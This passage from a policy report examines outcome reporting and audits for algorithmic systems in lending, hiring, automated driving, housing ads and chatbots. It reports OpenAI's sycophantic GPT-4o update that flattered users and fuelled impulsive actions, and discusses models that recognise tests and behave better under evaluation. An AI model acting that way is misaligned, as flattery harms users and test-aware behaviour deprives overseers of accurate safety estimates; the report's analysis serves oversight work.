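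Many lenders also keep race data away from the people who build the models, so that nobody can build race into one. At some firms, the builders could not see the results of the disparate impact test. They learned only that a model had failed and that they had to change it, not why it had failed. One lender gave its builders a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race. The lender limited how many times they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work back towards the demographic data. Other firms have begun to let the same team build the model and then test it in a separate step.

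When a lender wants to use a model that shows a disparity, staff often write a memo for regulators listing the model's inputs, performance, test results and any fairer alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them. The memo can be an honest record of a sufficient business justification, but several interviewees described firms that cared more about showing the regulator they had searched for alternatives than about finding a better model. A lawyer said their bank often did no statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data, partly because "we're not sure what we would change".

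The study is good evidence of how practitioners see their work, but it does not measure how much discrimination the work prevents. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own networks, and interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. They acknowledge that legal caution and a wish to make a good impression may have shaped the answers. However, people with those motives would be unlikely to invent the claim that their firm tests only because examiners might ask. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, a newsletter article by a member of the research team, states that nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without examinations.

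Even a perfect test of a lender's model before release would cover only part of the lending decision, because loan staff often overrule the software and the test cannot show how they will do that.

### After federal examiners stopped asking

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025. Under its notice to banks, *Fair Lending* (2025), examiners no longer request or review a bank's own analysis of its disparate impact risk. They still search HMDA data for possible disparate treatment. In October the OCC postponed all fair lending examinations until at least the end of January 2026, according to an internal email described in Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes ‘Debanking’* (2025).

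The CFPB's April 2026 rule then removed disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that has supported such claims under other laws, and notes that the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Black and colleagues reply that the courts that have considered it have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the change. Using a neutral criterion now violates the rule only if the criterion is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender applies it with discriminatory intent. Lenders therefore still have a reason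 to check their inputs for proxies, but much less reason to test a model's overall effect or look for a fairer model.

Courts may restore the old rule. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs is the second suit against the new rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some lenders also face state requirements. New Jersey's disparate impact rules took effect in late 2025, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a court to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

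If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, some probably test less now. The public cannot confirm this, because the interviews took place before the April rule and lenders do not publish their tests. A growing gap in mortgage denials would still appear in the public HMDA file, but federal examiners would no longer ask whether the lender had looked for a model with a smaller gap.

### A hiring system followed from end to end

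Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. When a vacancy arrives, an analyst turns the employer's requirements into keywords and filters, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows this process from the vacancy to the hiring decision, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each of which pairs one candidate with one vacancy.

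The totals looked fair. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of vacancy looked worse:

| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
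| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Analysts and the platform also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salaries were on average €1,147 lower than those of men's matches. Women's matches paid less than men's in 15 of the 20 sectors, so differences in industry do not fully explain the gap.

Equal hiring can coexist with unequal shortlisting, and may be a sign of it. Suppose analysts consider 1,000 women and 1,000 men and shortlist 90 women and 120 men, and employers then hire nine of each. The overall hiring rates are identical, but employers hire 10 percent of the shortlisted women and 7.5 percent of the shortlisted men. One explanation is that analysts hold women to a higher standard, so the women they shortlist are stronger candidates. This inference is another version of the outcome test and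 has the same weakness, because the groups might differ in other ways. In Barcelona, the hiring figures are also uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

Galdón-Clavell could not say how much of the gap came from the platform, the analysts or the candidates. The records contain no qualifications or work experience, much as the mortgage register once lacked credit scores. One person can also appear in many records, so the significance tests, which treat every record as independent, probably make the results look more certain than they are. This matters most for non-binary candidates, the smallest group. Analysts shortlisted them in 10 of 285 records, compared with about 34 at the men's rate, but those records may come from a small number of people.

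Several findings depended on seeing the system in operation. A review of TalentClue before release could not have shown which keywords Barcelona's analysts would choose or which profiles they would reject. Nor could it have predicted that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates would shrink from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded retraining of the software or other deliberate fix. An audit in only one of those years would have missed this change. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18 to 9 percent. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have fallen only to about 3.3 points, so something else must also have changed, but the records do not show what.

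Operational records were not enough on their own either. By inspecting how the search worked, Galdón-Clavell learned that TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and that Barcelona Activa does not record when they do. The hiring totals would have given nobody a reason to look for such a filter. If one analyst excluded women from building jobs and another excluded men from nursing jobs, the effects could cancel out in the totals. Between matching and shortlisting, women's share fell from 27.0 to 14.6 percent in real estate and architecture, and rose by 4.9 points in healthcare. Without a record of the filters, nobody can tell whether they caused any of this, so the inspection found a serious design flaw but did not prove that it had harmed anyone.

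The inspection also had limits. Neither the agency nor the audit team could see how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

Galdón-Clavell recommends that deployers monitor such systems continuously, in addition to periodic audits. Eticas, the organisation behind the study, carries out such audits and so has an interest in the recommendation. But the argument does not depend on trusting Eticas, because a test of the software alone would have missed whatever the analysts added. Some laws still require audits of only the software. New York City's hiring law, for example, covers automated hiring tools but not the process around them.

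### An update that passed its tests

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses catered to users even when this was bad for them. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company missed the problem.

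Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran standard sets of test prompts, had experienced staff talk to the model, tested for specific dangers and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions. The behaviour tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it released the update.

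The company believes several changes together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably rewarded the model for agreeing. The small trial before release could not reveal the mistake because it relied on much the same kind of approval.

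The trial collected outcome data from real users but measured the wrong outcome. If a law had required OpenAI to report user satisfaction, the update might have looked like an improvement.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback showed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of people harmed. OpenAI found the problem far sooner than a regulator usually learns of a mortgage denial, but only because it was monitoring its own product, and it published its explanation by choice.

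Sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days, unlike the hypothetical harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses. To catch the sycophancy, testers needed a test that penalised the model for agreeing when it should not have, rather than a larger sample. OpenAI later began adding such tests to its release process.

### When the model recognises the test

A conventional credit-scoring model gives the same score to the same application whether a lender or an auditor submits it, but developers of the most capable AI models cannot assume that theirs are this consistent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, reported in October 2026 that newer models more often produced text stating that they were being tested. Tests overstate the safety of a model that behaves better when it detects them.

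Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 real uses, but recognises 90 percent of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests, the developer would expect to see one harmful case instead of ten, and would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Running more tests would not correct the underestimate. After a million tests, the developer would have a precise estimate of one case in 10,000, which is a tenth of the true rate.

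The developer could also overestimate the danger. If a model treated a test as a game with no real victims, it might act more recklessly than in ordinary use. In either case, the auditor needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how that changes its behaviour. A model's statement that it is being tested is useful evidence, but a model could recognise a test without saying so.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, as OpenAI did when it had new models continue old conversations. They can also examine a model's internal calculations, although Tripathy and Buckmann's work on Gemma shows that information inside a model need not affect its ordinary decisions. Records from actual use avoid the main problem, that models may recognise tests, because the conditions are real. But these records still depend on someone recognising the harm,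 and a model that behaves differently when it expects monitoring could distort them.

### Audit duties in Europe and Illinois

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess job applicants or individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Before putting such a system on the market, the developer must carry out its own conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The Act does not require an outside auditor for these systems. This creates some of the same risks as lenders' internal reviews, because the company that wants to sell the system also judges whether it complies.

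The Act also requires checks after release. Under Article 72, the developer must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. But Galdón-Clavell points out that deployers hold much of the data on hiring. In Barcelona, TalentClue would need to know whom the analysts shortlisted, and even the agency had no record of the keywords and filters the analysts had used. The Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under these duties, however, the public gets no count of refused applicants broken down by sex or ethnicity, like the one HMDA provides for mortgages.

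None of these duties applies to hiring or credit systems yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated these changes from a larger package of digital laws so they would take effect before the original August deadline. The amendment also gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors, who cannot compare ethnic groups without data on applicants' ethnicity.

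Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in any US state. An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to overlook a problem, but the auditor's independence will matter little if the audit is too narrow.

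Elicitation's article notes that a few states have passed laws requiring AI companies to write and follow their own safety plans, including tests before release. It also summarises a paper on government systems by Escher, Banovic and Green, which argues that audits with narrow requirements can miss serious harms and faults in the wider system. Lenders' experience supports this concern, since a bank that refuses to give up any accuracy for a fairer model could still pass an audit of whether it follows its own policy.

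The same could have happened with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI followed its review process, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had completed each step might have approved the release. To catch the problem, the auditor would have had to ask why the process included no test for sycophancy, or take the expert testers' unease more seriously than OpenAI did.

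## Results from AI systems already subject to outcome reporting

The main audit duties in Europe and Illinois have yet to begin, but a few kinds of AI system have been subject to outcome reporting for years. Companies in the US must report crashes of automated vehicles, Meta has had to measure who sees its housing advertisements, and employers in New York City that use hiring software must publish its selection rates. In 2026 many US health insurers had to start publishing how often they refuse to approve treatment.

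### What triggers a crash report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 when the agency sought to renew it in 2026. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in the conditions it was built for. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

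The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers any crash on a public road in which the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
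|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
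| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier, stricter versions gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required them to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the filing for the 2026 renewal, explains that the agency's staff often took several days to follow up a one-day report, and that most companies contacted the agency directly after a serious crash anyway. The agency expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, at roughly two hours each. The average company would spend about 175 hours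 a year, and the total is 39 percent below the estimate for the earlier version.

The change makes it harder to follow a company's record over time. Suppose a company's robotaxis have 100 crashes a year, 30 of which are gentle bumps from other cars. The company would have reported all 100 under the old rules but would report only 70 under the new ones, even though its cars' driving hasn't improved.

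NHTSA publishes a downloadable file with one row for each report, after removing the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask it to withhold three more fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was built for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would need the system version to tell whether a software update had made a fleet more dangerous. NHTSA still receives all three fields, much as mortgage regulators receive the credit scores that the public mortgage file omits.

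### Crash counts without miles

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The web page that hosts the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, therefore warns that the counts are not adjusted for exposure. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes and another reports 15. If the first drove 30 million miles and the second drove 3 million, the first had the lower crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5.

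Crash counts for Level 2 systems also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes, because most of the cars belong to private owners. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost as soon as an air bag deploys. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A manufacturer with good data links will therefore report more crashes than an equally safe rival without them. Knowing the total miles driven would not fix this, since a fair comparison also needs the miles driven with the system engaged.

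Researchers can calculate crash rates for companies that voluntarily publish their mileage. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, combined the company's crash reports with its mileage. They estimated that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In a statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claimed twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, probably based on similar figures.

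These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The size of the benefit is less certain, because people often fail to report minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Another study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly avoided this problem by using liability claims. It found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Both studies depended on Waymo's cooperation, and a company with a worse record could keep its mileage private.

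Even with good mileage data, it takes a long time to measure a fleet's death rate. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. A fleet with an average death rate would have a 30 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without a death (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30). A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was below average.

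### What regulators learned from the reports

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after finding four reports of crashes in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. The reports let the agency connect crashes that no single owner or police department would have seen together, and its inquiries then revealed more. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact.

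The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not report it until June 27, 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The timing suggests that preparing the report, or the prospect of the regulator reading it, prompted the work, though Tesla could have had other reasons.

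In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covered about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency added six more recent crashes for review. That July it was still asking Tesla for information (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The reports had drawn attention to a possible defect, but 21 months later the agency had not finished establishing its cause or scope.

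Tesla had also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way, and the agency believes that Tesla may therefore have under-reported them. In a separate inquiry into late reports, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists about 120 Tesla reports that may have arrived too late, many of them several months or more after the crash. The list includes one of the reports behind the visibility investigation. Faulty communication equipment in the cars may explain some of the delays, but the agency had also received allegations that Tesla never reported some crashes that owners had described to the company in complaints or warranty claims. A company can meet the five-day deadline even if it learns of a crash months late, so prompt reporting depends on how well the company monitors for crashes.

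Crash reports are often one source among several. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), for instance, cites owners' complaints and media stories as well as mandatory reports. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. The agency opened an investigation the day it received the report, and recorded that the report had prompted it. The agency would have known about this crash without the reporting order, but companies may be more willing to notify it early when they know a written report is due within the week.

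### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, filed a crash report that was misleading even though every coded field was accurate. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

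Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's written reports to NHTSA left this out. The omission would not have changed a count of crashes in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. However, the dragging resulted from a software defect: the software had misjudged the collision and carried out a manoeuvre that made the injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change the software.

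Video exposed the omission, and California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 after obtaining the full recording. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The fines were tiny for a company of Cruise's size, but losing the permits stopped it from carrying passengers without a driver in California. As with Bank of America's false entries on race, the reporting duty gave the government grounds to punish the deception but did little to reveal it.

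### The school buses that Waymo passed

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while children were getting off. It hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation in October, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very probably happened before.

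The best evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally, according to School Transportation News. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations by the company's cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

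The cameras recorded the cars' behavior, but only Waymo could determine its cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no trouble around school buses until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and move off. A review of either component alone could easily have missed the problem, though a test with a stopped school bus might have caught it.

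Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. The company was therefore already measuring the rate of the harmful behaviour, but the crash-reporting order did not require the company to report it. A duty to report serious traffic violations that a company detects through its own monitoring would have covered these events, and would have added little work for a company that already counts them.

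Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between November 5 and 17, and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. The district complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, but violations continued after all the cars had it. By late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). It had asked Waymo to stay off the roads at the start and end of the school day, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined.

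One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on January 12, then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan to confirm that it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The camera footage would look much like that of the earlier violations, but a software change to stop cars from trying to avoid blocking the bus could not have prevented this one. The remedy would have to change the assistant's training, the video the assistant saw, or remote workers' ability to overrule the car.

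In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. So the fix did not end the problem, but the rate of incidents may have fallen. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix, while the agency's investigation continued for almost a year after it. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of school, 60 percent would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. In Austin the district's count rose by only four in the nine weeks after its letter, though that period included school holidays.

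Waymo has replied that its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting one. The first event Waymo traced to the fault led to no citation.

These figures also don't compare Waymo with human drivers, who pass stopped school buses often enough that Austin bought the cameras. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's cars may well do this less often per mile than people. Still, a single software release can introduce the same fault into thousands of cars at once, and this fault was not apparent from the company's low injury rate.

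### Who sees a housing advertisement

Housing ads on Meta's platforms can influence who applies, a problem that mortgage lenders' registers also miss. In 2019 the US housing department accused Facebook (now Meta) of letting advertisers exclude people from housing ads, for example by drawing a red line around neighbourhoods on a map. It also objected to Facebook's delivery software, which showed ads to the people it predicted were most likely to be interested. Even when an advertiser targeted everyone in a city, those predictions could skew the audience by race or sex.

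The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and withdrew a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The most important term required Meta to build software it called the Variance Reduction System. The software compares the people who were eligible to see a housing ad with the people who saw it, and adjusts later showings to make the two groups more similar. Suppose 52 percent of the eligible audience are women, but only 40 percent of the people who have seen the ad so far are. The system would show the ad to more women to narrow the gap of 12 percentage points.

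*Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026), a mortgage lawyer's article in National Mortgage Professional, gives the settlement's targets. By the end of 2023, at least 91.7 percent of housing ads had to have a gap of no more than 10 percent by sex, and at least 81 percent had to meet the same limit by estimated race and ethnicity. These figures are the minimum the settlement required, not measured results.

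The main strength of this measure is its denominator, since Meta knows both who could have seen each ad and who did. But the targets allow as many as 19 ads in 100 to have a racial gap of any size. The limit also ignores direction, so Meta could meet it even if every ad reached slightly fewer Black users than it should, as long as each gap stayed within 10 percent. The comparison also starts from the audience the advertiser chose, so if a lender advertises only in mostly white suburbs, an ad can match its eligible audience perfectly while hardly any Black families see it. A mortgage register is better at revealing that kind of exclusion, since the lender's applications would come mainly from the same suburbs.

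An outside firm checked Meta's figures. According to Marketing Dive, Meta and the Justice Department jointly chose the consultancy Guidehouse to review the system, and the court had final authority over disputes. Appel (2023) reports that Meta hired the firm. A company that pays its own reviewer has some influence over it, but the government's part in the choice and the court's supervision reduce that influence. No one checks crash reports or mortgage registers as regularly.

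The compliance reports went to the Justice Department and the reviewer. A lender could not demand the figures for its own ads, even though it can be liable under the Fair Housing Act for how it advertises. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight and regular review would last until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta has since been free to abandon the targets and stop reporting. A settlement can require detailed measurement from one company, but it does not bind other advertising platforms, and it expires. HMDA would also have expired if Congress had not kept renewing it.

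### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has assessed it for bias within the past year. The audit results are mostly outcome data. The employer must publish the share of candidates the tool selected in each group, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also publish each group's adverse impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

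A tool that selected 30 percent of men and 22 percent of women would have a ratio of 0.73 for women, which fails the four-fifths rule. The employer could publish this figure and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Other laws against employment discrimination still apply, and a rejected candidate could use the published figure to help bring a case.

The auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. If the tool selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men at one employer, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.50. If it selects 400 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men at the other employers combined, the pooled ratio is 0.95. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, and the published ratios then don't describe actual candidates.

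The law's biggest weakness is its narrow coverage. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer who decides that a recruiter's opinion counts for at least as much as the score can conclude that the law does not apply, and need not tell anyone. Employers with poor ratios have the most to gain from deciding this, so the published ratios probably give too favourable a picture.

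*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 student investigators. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates that a tool was in use. The title reflects the difficulty of interpreting a missing report from outside. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. HMDA avoids most of this uncertainty by basing the duty to report on facts that regulators can check, such as a lender's assets and number of loans.

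The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters were misrouted.

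The shortage of complaints is unsurprising because candidates who get a rejection email cannot know that software produced it unless the employer posts a notice, and employers that ignore the law do not post one. The penalties are also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Health insurers' approval figures

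Many US health insurers require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments, a process called prior authorisation. Some insurers use software to help decide these requests. Under a 2024 federal rule, insurers in several government programmes, including the private Medicare plans for older people, had to publish their first annual figures on these requests by March 31, 2026. The figures give the percentages approved, denied, and approved after an appeal, along with the average and median time taken to decide. The rule excludes drugs and does not cover most employer-provided insurance.

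Unlike the crash data, these figures include a denominator. But they combine all treatments and do not separate decisions that involved AI from those that people made alone. For example, an insurer whose staff denied 5 percent of 80,000 requests and whose software denied 15 percent of 20,000 would publish a denial rate of 7 percent. If it then moved another 20,000 similar requests from staff to software, the rate would rise to 9 percent, and a reader could not tell whether the cause was the software, a new policy or sicker patients. The totals would still show patients which insurers deny requests most often.

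### How the regimes compare

| | Vehicle crashes | Meta's housing ads | New York hiring tools | Prior authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies the regulator names | One company, for a fixed term | Employers that consider themselves covered | Insurers in certain government programmes |
| Denominator | None | People eligible to see each ad | Candidates assessed | Requests decided |
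| Form of the data | One row per report | Share of ads within a limit | Totals by group | Totals for all treatments |
| Check on the figures | Investigations after the event | Outside reviewer and court | Independent auditor, but little checking of who publishes | No separate audit |
| Consequence of bad results | Possible investigation and recall | Court enforcement | None under this law | None under this rule |

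The crash-reporting order has the poorest denominator data of the four but has led to the most visible action. NHTSA can investigate a handful of similar crashes without knowing the rate, because a defect can justify a recall even if the cars are safer than human drivers on average. A regulator looking for discrimination, however, needs rates and needs to know that the companies with the worst rates have reported them.

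Outsiders with their own records caught several of the failures. School buses had cameras, California's motor vehicle department obtained a video, and the comptroller's auditors repeated the city's checks. A mandatory report is much more trustworthy when someone else holds evidence that could contradict it. Such evidence is easier to obtain for cars on public streets than for software that ranks job applicants.

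Mortgage regulators have a stronger tool, routine examinations, which Black and colleagues describe as almost completely absent from recent proposals to address algorithmic discrimination. If New York's inspectors had been able to routinely visit employers and ask to see their hiring software, an employer that published nothing would at least have had to explain why.

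## Outcome reporting for general-purpose assistants and agents

Every row in a mortgage register has an applicant, a decision and a date, but most uses of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT have no equivalent. Someone may ask about chest pain, then a recipe, then the chest pain again a week later, and the assistant never approves or refuses anything. The company may not know who is asking. Reporting is also difficult for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, because they can harm people who never used them. If an agent writes code with a security flaw and a thief exploits it eight months later, the victims will not appear in the deployer's records.

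A reported harm rate can vary widely depending on whether the company counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a week and send 100,000 messages in 10,000 conversations. Two users receive dangerous medical advice, spread over three conversations and five messages. The harm rate is 0.2 percent of users, 0.03 percent of conversations or 0.005 percent of messages. All three figures are correct, but the first is 40 times the last, and a company free to choose would probably publish the lowest.

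Some uses fit the mortgage pattern. The same model might draft emails for one customer and assess benefit claims for another, and a benefit claim has a claimant, a decision and often an appeal. A reporting rule for benefit claims could borrow a lot from HMDA. For open-ended conversations and agents, companies and legislators have so far tried estimates, counts and case reports.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

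OpenAI published the most detailed figures on chatbot users at risk, though it had no duty to do so. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. With advice from clinicians, the company wrote guides to the warning signs and to good and bad replies. It then used a detection system to search real conversations, and compared the updated GPT-5 model with the version it had released that August.

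The last column below converts the company's scores on deliberately difficult test conversations into the reduction in bad replies, so they can be compared with the results from real use.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in bad replies, real use | Fall in bad replies, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
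| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 94% |

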